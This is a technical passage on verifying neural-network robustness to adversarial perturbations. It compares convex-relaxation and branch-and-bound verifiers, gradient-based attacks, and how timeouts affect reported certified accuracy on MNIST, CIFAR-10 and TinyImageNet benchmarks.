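Salman and colleagues asked how much certified accuracy verifiers lose when they approximate instead of solving linear programs. In their framework, a verifier relaxes each non-linear layer separately, bounding its output below by a convex function and above by a concave one. The optimal relaxation uses the highest such convex function and the lowest such concave one, which for a ReLU gives the triangle relaxation.

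The framework covers interval bounds, CROWN, DeepPoly and several verifiers that solve a dual problem, in which any choice of certain multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and most other common units, the best dual bound equals the bound from the optimal relaxation. None of these methods can therefore give a tighter bound than the optimal relaxation, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier.

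They then computed the limit layer by layer. For each unit, they solved two linear programs to find the lowest and highest values of its input, and used the results to build the triangles for the next layer. They bounded the margins with a last set of linear programs. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a fast greedy method by Wong and Kolter, PGD, and the MILP verifier with a limit of 3,600 seconds per image. The table gives the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, again in percentages of the test set.

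| Training | ε | A (PGD) | R (MILP) | C, optimal relaxation | C, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.94 | 86.52–89.84 | 73.59 | 64.89 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63 | 5.96–46.63 | 2.05 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 95.83 | 94.22–95.82 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 84.14 | 65.63–83.75 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 66.15 | 63.67 | 62.50 | 58.33 |
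| Certified | 0.3 | 42.71 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 33.15 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 18.15 | 16.83 | 16.38 | 12.11 |

On networks trained normally or with PGD, the optimal relaxation closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between PGD and the greedy method. Salman and colleagues concluded that better algorithms within the framework would not make verification tight.

The certified-trained networks fit this conclusion less well. At ε = 0.3, the greedy method fell 7.00 points short of R and the optimal relaxation only 0.32, so the optimal relaxation certified 95% of the robust inputs that the greedy method missed. Its certified accuracy was still 2.88 points below the PGD accuracy, but 2.56 of those points came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Salman and colleagues acknowledged the large relative improvement at such radii but gave it little weight, since it amounted to only 4 to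 7 points on networks that already made many errors.

How well the assumption about PGD holds therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. The optimal relaxation accounted for at least 79% of the gap on the ordinary network at ε = 0.02 and at least 73% on the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.03. On the certified-trained networks at ε = 0.2 and above, PGD accounted for more than two thirds of the gap, mainly because the relaxation had few misses left, since PGD had not become much worse. The assumption remains untested for the ordinary network at ε = 0.05. The solver found no more adversarial examples than PGD but left 40.67% of the images undecided, so the verifier could account for anywhere from 3.91 to 44.58 points of the gap.

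On ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each verifier could certify and the smallest at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for certified-trained ones. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 2, and certified training did not consistently lower it, possibly because the search tested the certified-trained networks far outside the radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) for which they were trained. For one of these networks, the average certified radius was 0.078 and PGD's was 0.157. Tjeng and colleagues had found that the number of unstable ReLUs in a certified-trained MNIST network jumped as soon as the radius exceeded the one used in training.

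These ratios also include PGD's error, since the nearest adversarial example may be closer than the nearest one PGD finds. Judging by exact distances, much of the difference still seems to come from the verifier. On tiny, ordinarily trained MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius was less than half the true one, on average over 100 images.

The barrier applies only to verifiers within the framework. Salman and colleagues tested the 500-ReLU network on which the MILP solver had failed for so many images. (They list it as PGD-trained, but its weights and error rates match those of the network trained with semidefinite programming.) The optimal relaxation within the framework certified 39.86% of the images, while the verifier used to train the network, which lies outside the framework, certified 65.23%. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets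 past the barrier by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, while still handling one ReLU at a time. A fast verifier based on this idea outperformed the best possible verifier within the original framework.

### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

Exact methods can also show how close an attack comes to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. They attacked a network with 72 hidden units, using ten MNIST images and all nine wrong classes for each. They then used the complete verifier Reluplex to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

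Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on a version trained on PGD's adversarial examples. On both networks, the true minimum distance was on average about 12% below the distance the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks are close to the best possible. But the difference was 30% or 40% in many cases, because the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example. Taking a small step towards the known solution before the attack helped in these cases, but random steps did not help much.

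How much a 12% overshoot changes A, and so how much the attack adds to the gap, depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.088 and the attack finds one only at 0.1, the attack fails at radii from 0.088 up to 0.1 and gives the right answer at every other radius. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) introduced an attack that searches the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. It found closer adversarial examples than Carlini–Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

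For larger networks, where R is unknown, a stronger attack can reveal part of A − R. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification and another that uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Many of those papers had relied on PGD or weaker attacks.

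The improved versions of PGD start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. One of them also replaces the usual loss with the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Across 43 models, the best standard setting of PGD gave an average accuracy of 54.84%. Changing only the loss reduced this to 50.47%, and adding the adaptive steps reduced it to 48.53%. Standard PGD therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 6.31 points on average.

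The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so R stays the same. Apart from rounding, C also stays the same for the relaxations described above, because every bound on a margin grows by the same factor. But the larger scores can flatten the usual loss and make PGD fail, as on the very confident networks that Lee and Chandrakasan described. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. The gap can therefore widen while the part due to the verifier stays the same.

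More recent comparisons give different estimates of how much PGD misses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255 but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so the attack would account for at least 8.88 points of any gap measured with PGD. On ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step typically came within 1% of an ensemble that needs much more computation, and that the adaptive version of PGD often did no better than the fixed-step one. This agreement is only weak evidence that PGD gives nearly the true robust accuracy on those models, since all the attacks may miss the same adversarial examples.

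Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, showed that images can survive strong attacks and still have adversarial examples. Their attack searches over which ReLUs are on or off, as a complete verifier does, rather than through the space of images. Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, describe the test set as images that no verifier could certify and that had survived both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts. The new attack broke some of them, and it was faster and more successful than a general MILP solver used as an attack. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier for larger networks.

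Some papers on certified training therefore also use the verifier's own search for counterexamples when they compute A. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) counts an image as empirically robust only if 40-step PGD and the attacks run during branch and bound both fail.

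## The same networks tested with successive verifiers

Exact methods cannot compute R for larger networks, but researchers can still measure changes in R − C by running two verifiers on the same network and images, at the same radius, and comparing both with the same PGD result. R, A and the attack's part of the gap, A − R, are then the same for both verifiers. If the newer verifier certifies 5 percentage points more than the older one, its R − C is exactly 5 points smaller, even though neither value of R − C is known. The gain must come from the verifier, its settings or the amount of computation it is allowed.

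*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced a verifier called SDP-FO and began the longest record of this kind. Later papers have tested their own verifiers on seven of its convolutional networks, one for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. The smaller architecture, CNN-A, has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 units, and the larger, CNN-B, has about 2 million weights and 20,000 units. The networks were trained on ordinary images, adversarial examples or both, and nothing in their training tightened a verifier's bounds.

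### What each verifier adds to the bounds

SDP-FO exactly describes a ReLU with input v and output y by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0. It then replaces every product of two units with a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these variables be positive semidefinite, a condition that all true products meet. Because the products link units, the relaxation covers many ReLUs jointly. A standard solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 units. SDP-FO instead searches over multipliers. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of units.

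PRIMA, from 2021, also relaxes groups of ReLUs together, but with linear constraints, which are cheaper to handle.

β-CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced, combines CROWN's fast bounds with branch and bound. After a split, the verifier knows that some unit's input v is at least 0 (on) or at most 0 (off). For a unit that is on, β-CROWN subtracts βv from its lower bound on the margin, with β ≥ 0, and for a unit that is off it adds βv. Wherever the split's condition holds, this change can only lower the value, so the minimum over the whole input region is still a valid bound. Gradient ascent then looks for the β that makes this minimum as high as possible.

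The earlier two-ReLU network, with margin 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the effect. With ReLU(x) on, the triangle relaxation gives a margin of at least

0.1 + x − 0.25(x + 1) = 0.75x − 0.15.

The minimum of this expression is −0.9 over the original range of x, from −1 to 1. Subtracting 0.75x leaves a constant −0.15, which is also the expression's minimum for x ≥ 0. The multiplier therefore gives the best bound that the split allows with that triangle.

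GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to β-CROWN. These are extra linear inequalities that exclude some of the false combinations a relaxation permits. GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which restricts it to fairly small networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. Once the search has shown that a certain combination of on and off units contains no counterexample, it can exclude that combination everywhere. With z = 1 for a unit that is on and z = 0 for one that is off, the cut is

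(sum of z over the "on" units) − (sum of z over the "off" units) ≤ (number of "on" units) − 1.

In the two-ReLU network, ReLU(x − 0.5) cannot be on while ReLU(x) is off, so its z can never exceed the z of ReLU(x). A condition on fewer units excludes more cases, so BICCOS strengthens a cut by dropping units from the combination as long as the proof still succeeds. It also starts with several search trees in parallel, since a cut found in one tree is valid in all of them.

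*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) improves the bounds on units inside the network. Recomputing these bounds after every split takes a lot of computation, so earlier implementations kept the ones from before the first split. In the example, keeping the old triangle for ReLU(x − 0.5) leaves a bound of −0.15 on both sides of the split, so the verifier has to split again. Clipping uses the split as a constraint on the input, which narrows the range of x on each side and raises both bounds to 0.1, as in the earlier table of cases.

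In a real network, a split is usually on a hidden unit, so the constraint is a linear inequality over many pixels. Clip-and-Verify can use this constraint to shrink the range of each pixel or to tighten the bounds on selected units directly. Zhou and colleagues' routine for the second option took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

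### Results from 2020 to 2025

The table's SDP-FO, PRIMA and 2021 β-CROWN columns come from *Beta-CROWN*. The β-CROWN rerun, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS columns come from the BICCOS paper, and the last column, which adds clipping to BICCOS, comes from Zhou and colleagues. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Accuracies and gaps are percentages of the test images, and the means are over the seven networks.

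| Network | PGD bound | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN, 2021 | β-CROWN, rerun | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
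| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Mean accuracy | 59.3 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| Mean gap | – | 18.0 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Share of SDP-FO's gap closed | – | 0% | 15% | 51% | 56% | 69% | 83% | 80% |
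| Mean time per image | – | over 20 h | 82 s | 19 s | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | 8.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Images | 200 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

β-CROWN made the largest step, closing another 35% of SDP-FO's gap after PRIMA had closed 15%. More than half of that step came from the MNIST network, where certified accuracy rose by 26 points. On the six CIFAR-10 networks alone, β-CROWN's step closed 20% of the original gap, about as much as PRIMA's before it or GCP-CROWN's after it.

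BICCOS closed 97% of the original gap on the MNIST network but only about two thirds on CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv. Network size alone does not explain the difference, because BICCOS closed 91% of the gap on CNN-B-Adv-4, which has the same architecture as CNN-B-Adv.

The comparison with SDP-FO is the least exact. *Beta-CROWN* quotes SDP-FO's published results, which Dathathri and colleagues measured on 500 images. Figures such as 43.4% cannot come from 200 images, because accuracy on 200 images is always a multiple of 0.5%. On the four CIFAR-10 networks in their main results, the PGD accuracy that Dathathri and colleagues measured is on average 1.1 points lower than the bound in the table, so the table overstates SDP-FO's gap on those networks by about a point.

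Extra computing time cannot explain β-CROWN's gains over SDP-FO, which took up to three hours on a graphics processor to check one image against one wrong class. *Beta-CROWN* estimates that SDP-FO would need 5,400 processor hours for 200 images, while β-CROWN averaged 19 seconds per image. PRIMA was also slower than β-CROWN, even though it used 20 ordinary processors and β-CROWN used one with a graphics processor.

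Newer code and hardware account for part of the later progress. When the BICCOS paper reran β-CROWN, its certified accuracy was on average 1.0 point higher than in 2021, and it took about a fifth of the time. The paper also reran GCP-CROWN and gave all three verifiers the same limit of 200 seconds, so the differences in certified accuracy among them come from the cuts and the search rather than newer code or hardware. The mean times are harder to compare because they leave out images on which a verifier timed out, so a verifier that solves more of the hard images can appear slower.

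The apparent drop in the last column also comes from a rerun. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, BICCOS certified only 51.0% on CNN-B-Adv and 59.5% on CNN-B-Adv-4, compared with 54.5% and 62.0% in its own paper. Over all seven networks, it produced 13 fewer proofs in total, out of 1,400 possible. Adding clipping to BICCOS gained four proofs and reduced its mean time from 6.6 to 5.2 seconds, while adding it to plain β-CROWN gained 15 proofs. The change of setup therefore affected BICCOS's certified accuracy about three times as much as clipping did.

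*Beta-CROWN* also compares verifiers on nine other networks, with 1,000 images for each. β-CROWN closed 80% of the gap that CROWN had left, but the result varied greatly between networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the gap fell from 57.4 points to 0.5. On an MNIST network with eight layers of only 100 units each, a gap of 20.0 points remained. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy reached the PGD bound of 24.8%, so R is exactly 24.8% for those images and PGD had not missed any vulnerable images.

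### What later proofs establish about earlier gaps

If a new verifier certifies an image that earlier verifiers could not, the image was already robust, because the network has not changed. These newly certified images are some of the robust images that the earlier verifiers missed, so their number is a lower bound on the earlier R − C.

Tjeng and colleagues tested the 500-ReLU network with their solver and an incomplete verifier, which together certified 72.91% of the test set and left 12.73% undecided. Dathathri and colleagues appear to have tested the same network, since both papers list 69.2% for the mixed-integer method. SDP-FO certified 85.2% of the 500 images they used, and PGD accuracy was 86.4%. Allowing for the different samples, nearly all the undecided images were robust.

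The same reasoning applies to the seven networks. The later papers report identical PGD bounds and only multiples of 0.5%, so they almost certainly used the same 200 images. The best certified accuracy reported for each network in any of these papers averages 56.5%. PRIMA's mean was 44.1%, so it missed at least 12.4 percentage points of robust images, or 82% of its gap. β-CROWN missed at least 6.1 points in 2021, or 69% of its gap. Calculating these shares required proofs that did not exist in 2021.

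The proofs also show that attacks PGD missed can account for no more than the gap left by the best verifier, a mean of 2.8 points. On the MNIST network no gap is left, because two variants of BICCOS reached the PGD bound of 76.5%. The earlier gaps on that network therefore came entirely from robust inputs that the verifiers failed to prove. On CNN-B-Adv, 10.5 points remain, which could come from unproven robust inputs, missed attacks or both. Verifiers may already have found counterexamples for some of these inputs, since the PGD bound is the same in every paper and so probably doesn't include the verifiers' results.

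These inferences require the later verifiers to be sound, because a false proof would look like progress. "Missed" also means different things for different verifiers. More time would not have tightened the relaxations in SDP-FO and PRIMA beyond a certain point, whereas β-CROWN and its successors missed only what they could not finish within the time limit.

A rise in C can also understate what the older verifier missed, because the rise equals the number of images that only the new verifier certifies minus the number that only the old one certifies. On the MNIST network, GCP-CROWN certified one image fewer than the β-CROWN rerun, but it is unclear from the totals whether it lost one image or lost several and gained others.

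### Verifiers that miss different inputs

If two sound verifiers certify different images, combining their proofs raises C without improving either verifier. Maleki and colleagues use this fact in their method, Cascading Robustness Verification. It first runs a verifier that needs little compute, then passes only the images that remain uncertified to one that needs more. An image counts as certified if any verifier proves it robust, so the cascade's C is the size of the union of the certified sets and cannot be lower than the best single verifier's. An image that any verifier falsely certified would also be counted.

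The tests applied a linear relaxation and then a semidefinite one to two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each. The table gives the results, in percent, for the network trained with a semidefinite bound.

| ε | PGD bound | Linear | Semidefinite | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 42 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.15 | 84 | 14 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 14 | 66 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 14 | 22 | 36 |

At ε = 0.1, the cascade certified no more than the semidefinite verifier but saved 42% of its time. At ε = 0.25, it certified 36%, exactly the sum of 14% and 22%, so the two verifiers had no certified image in common. The gap below the PGD bound fell from 20 points to 6. At least 14 points of the semidefinite verifier's gap were therefore its own misses. (The paper's introduction puts the upper bound at 48% instead of 42%, which would make both gaps 6 points wider.)

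Maleki and colleagues expected the semidefinite verifier to certify everything that the linear one did, because its relaxation is tighter. They attribute the exceptions to runs in which the semidefinite solver failed to converge. R − C can therefore reflect numerical failures as well as loose bounds and unfinished searches.

The experiment is small. Every percentage is even, which suggests about 50 images, so the 14 points would be seven images. The results for the second network are also questionable. At all four radii, the paper reports the same certified accuracy for the semidefinite verifier on both networks, and the same mean running time to a hundredth of a minute. Two separate sets of measurements would be very unlikely to match this closely.

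*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, running eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from the research literature, with 100 images per network and an hour per problem. The main results use ε = 0.012. The paper uses two measures of how much each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the number of additional problems solved when it is added to a set of tools built up one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

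The results for three tools that use graphics processors, on 2,500 problems from MNIST networks with ReLUs, show how far these measures can differ.

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

Together the three verifiers solved 2,308 problems. β-CROWN solved the most, but MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every one of those, so removing β-CROWN would not lower the total. A verifier's Shapley value is the average number of problems it adds across the six possible orders of the three. β-CROWN still has the highest because it adds many problems when it comes early. It adds 2,247 in each of the two orders where it comes first, 1,102 when it follows only BaDNB, 197 when it follows only MN-BaB, and none in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of about 966.

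However, "solved" includes counterexamples, and only proofs of robustness count towards C. The distinction matters most for the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, where 2,262 of the 2,364 problems solved by these three tools ended in a counterexample. In a separate count of proofs by all eight verifiers, BaDNB proved 86 CIFAR-10 images robust, β-CROWN proved 61, and no other tool proved more than 26. BaDNB accounted for 65% of the marginal contributions and β-CROWN for 35%, so each certified some images that none of the other seven tools did.

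On MNIST, over nine radii, Marabou produced 9,290 proofs and β-CROWN produced 17,433, but Marabou accounted for 61% of the marginal contributions and β-CROWN for 4%. Part of Marabou's advantage may come from the time limits. König divided the time limit for tools that need graphics processors by 46.9 to equalise costs when comparing them with tools that run on ordinary processors, such as Marabou, and probably did so for this count too.

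Not all of these differences reflect the quality of the bounds. BaDNB left many MNIST problems unsolved because it did not support the network's structure or failed for other technical reasons. Combining tools brings only a modest gain when the total time stays the same. Neurify and VeriNet, which both run on CPUs, solved 963 CIFAR-10 problems when they split the hour, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

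### Tuning on familiar networks

Five years of work on the same seven networks and 200 images may have produced verifiers that suit those networks especially well. Developers can see which splitting rule or type of cut helps on them and set their defaults to match. The best choice varies by network. On CNN-B-Adv, the basic version of BICCOS certified 52.0% of images, and the default version, which switches features on or off according to the network, certified 54.5%. On the MNIST network, the basic version did better, with 76.5% against 75.5%.

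Tuning cannot make a sound verifier prove something false, so the lower bounds on what earlier verifiers missed still hold. But tuning does make results on these networks weaker evidence about other networks. König ran every tool with its default settings, as an outside user might, and BaDNB solved 2,332 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, while β-CROWN solved 1,828. In the 2022 verification competition, where developers could adapt their tools to the benchmarks beforehand, β-CROWN dominated the other tools that used graphics processors. König attributes the contrast mainly to the larger and more varied set of networks, so it does not isolate the effect of tuning.

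Dathathri and colleagues noticed that SDP-FO's gap widened as networks grew. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, moving from β-CROWN to BICCOS with clipping closed 55% of β-CROWN's gap on the seven familiar networks, but only 24% and 41% on competition benchmarks of larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, respectively. GCP-CROWN's cuts brought no gain on these two benchmarks because the mixed-integer solver that generates them could not handle networks of that size.

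Progress under the ℓ∞ norm has not carried over fully to other kinds of perturbation either. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, again on 200 images. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS improved greatly on the version of CROWN with optimised slopes but still certified far fewer images than SDP-CROWN, which adds a semidefinite relaxation to CROWN's bounds. In most cases SDP-CROWN came close to the PGD bound, so most of the images that the other three had left undecided in those cases were robust.

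## How the time limit changes the undecided share

β-CROWN and its successors would settle every input if they could run for long enough, so the inputs they leave undecided depend on when someone stops them. A longer limit, a faster processor or better settings can lower the undecided share without any change to the network or the test images.

### Timeouts and "unknown" results

When a branch-and-bound run times out, a longer run may still produce a proof or a counterexample. If an incomplete verifier's bound is not positive, it returns "unknown", often within seconds, and a longer time limit would not change that answer.

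Extra time also affects robust and non-robust inputs differently. On a non-robust input, a single counterexample ends the search, so a verifier can save time by starting with the cases most likely to contain one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) proposes such a method, with a variant that sometimes tries a less promising case to avoid getting stuck after a poor guess. The order makes no difference on a robust input, because the verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every case.

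Results tables rarely separate timeouts from "unknown" answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives no points for a timeout, an "unknown" or a crash. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD, then computes CROWN bounds, and never splits a problem into cases. On one set of 60 hard instances, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, the full verifier built around β-CROWN, each found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 27 proofs and SuperSimple found none. The published running times show a dash for every remaining instance, 49 for SuperSimple and 22 for α,β-CROWN. More time might have helped α,β-CROWN, but it could not have helped SuperSimple where its bounds were too loose.

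Running times can help distinguish instances that ran out of time from those left undecided for other reasons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) plots running times for verifiers that check neural networks as program code, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive results came close to the limit. Almost a third came in the first few seconds, because many of the tools rejected a large number of instances, and a longer limit could not have reduced that third.

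Some tools further obscure the difference between violated and undecided properties by returning "violated" when they have only failed to find a proof. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns against accepting a "violated" result without a counterexample.

### Three ways to count a timeout

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the last step was to run a complete verifier. The network misclassified 200 images, PGD and the verifier found adversarial examples for another 290, and the verifier proved 450 robust. It ran out of time on the remaining 60. If U is the undecided share, a researcher could report robust accuracy in three ways.

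| Treatment of the 60 timeouts | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not robust | C | 450/1,000 = 45.0% |
| Count them as robust | C + U | 510/1,000 = 51.0% |
| Drop them | C/(1 − U) | 450/940 = 47.9% |

Counting timeouts as not robust gives the certified accuracy, a lower bound on the true robust accuracy R, and counting them as robust gives an upper bound. Dropping them always gives a figure between the two, but it equals R only if the timed-out images are robust at the same rate as the settled ones, which here would mean about 29 of the 60. There is little reason to expect this, since the settled images include the 200 that the network gets wrong without a perturbation, and those never time out.

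Excluding timeouts can also raise a verifier's score when it decides fewer images. Suppose a shorter limit stops the verifier before it finds the 40 counterexamples that PGD had missed. The number of proofs stays at 450, but the number of timeouts rises to 100, so the score increases from 47.9% to 450/900, or 50.0%. A verifier that proved one image robust and timed out on all the others would score 100%.

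How timeouts are counted also matters in other uses of verifiers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. One of its procedures checks each component in turn and removes it if the smaller circuit still provably matches the full network throughout a region of inputs. If a timeout counts as a failed check, the component stays, so the final circuit keeps its guarantee but may be larger than necessary. If it counts as a pass, the component is removed without proof and the guarantee is lost. A success rate that left out the timed-out checks would describe only the circuits and inputs that were easy to verify.

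### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, based on six convolutional networks with certified training. Before selecting any instances, he ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs alone took about 832 hours.

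The table shows the published figures under each of the three treatments. The last column gives percentages of the images that did not time out, and the other columns give percentages of all 10,000 images.

| Dataset and ε | Network | C | Timeouts | Timeouts as robust | Timeouts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 | 70.36 |
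| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 | 35.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 | 35.06 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 | 28.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 | 29.53 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CNN-7 leads its wide version by 5.76 points in certified accuracy. If all the timed-out images are robust, the wide network leads by 1.99 points. Excluding those images leaves the two almost level. The true robust accuracy of CNN-7 lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wide network between 60.28% and 74.61%, so these results do not show which network is more robust.

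The wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so it gains more if many of them are robust. If the same fraction p of the timed-out images is robust for both networks, the wide one is ahead when

60.28 + 14.33p > 66.04 + 6.58p,

which means p must exceed about 0.74. That is far from impossible. Dathathri and colleagues' results on the 500-ReLU network showed that nearly all the images left undecided by earlier verifiers were robust.

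The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but a reversal looks less likely. At ε = 8/255, the wide network would need at least 90 more robust images among its 132 timeouts than CNN-7 has among its 134 to overtake it. On TinyImageNet, where the wide network is ahead, CNN-7 would need at least 55 more among its 236 timeouts than the wide network has among its 401. If p is the same for both networks in a pair, neither order changes, whatever its value.

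The upper ends of these ranges assume that every α,β-CROWN run on a correctly classified image ended in a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or a timeout. If some runs ended in a memory error or another failure, R could be higher.

For someone who needs a guarantee within 1,000 seconds, CNN-7 is the better CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, because α,β-CROWN can provide one for more images. The comparison is misleading only as evidence of how many images are actually robust, because part of CNN-7's advantage may be that it is easier to verify.

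### The same networks under the competition's limits

The benchmark contains ten instances from each network. Kaulen grouped the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in the original run and sampled from each group.

| Original running time | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

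Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original runs, so the share of benchmark instances a tool settles does not estimate the share it would settle on a full test set.

In the competition, the limits for the 60 instances added up to six hours, an average of 360 seconds each, which is just over a third of the original 1,000. Individual limits must have varied, because NeuralSAT completed one proof after 531 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled the most instances, 38. Vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI coding agent, settled 33, with 22 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and NeuralSAT settled 20.

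Together, the tools settled 39 instances, three fewer than the 42 that α,β-CROWN settled alone in the original run. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for every instance where any tool did. The other tools settled only one instance that α,β-CROWN did not. Vibecheck found a counterexample to it in 4.2 seconds, so it was not robust. An analyst who saw only α,β-CROWN's results might have counted that image as a robust input that the verifier failed to certify.

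The published results list each network's ten instances together, and the running times suggest that these follow the order of the four groups. If so, α,β-CROWN failed on six of the 18 instances that had originally taken it 100 to 1,000 seconds, and all six were from two of the networks. It also found counterexamples for two of the 18 original timeouts, both in under 30 seconds. Vibecheck's extra counterexample would be a third. No tool proved any of the original timeouts robust.

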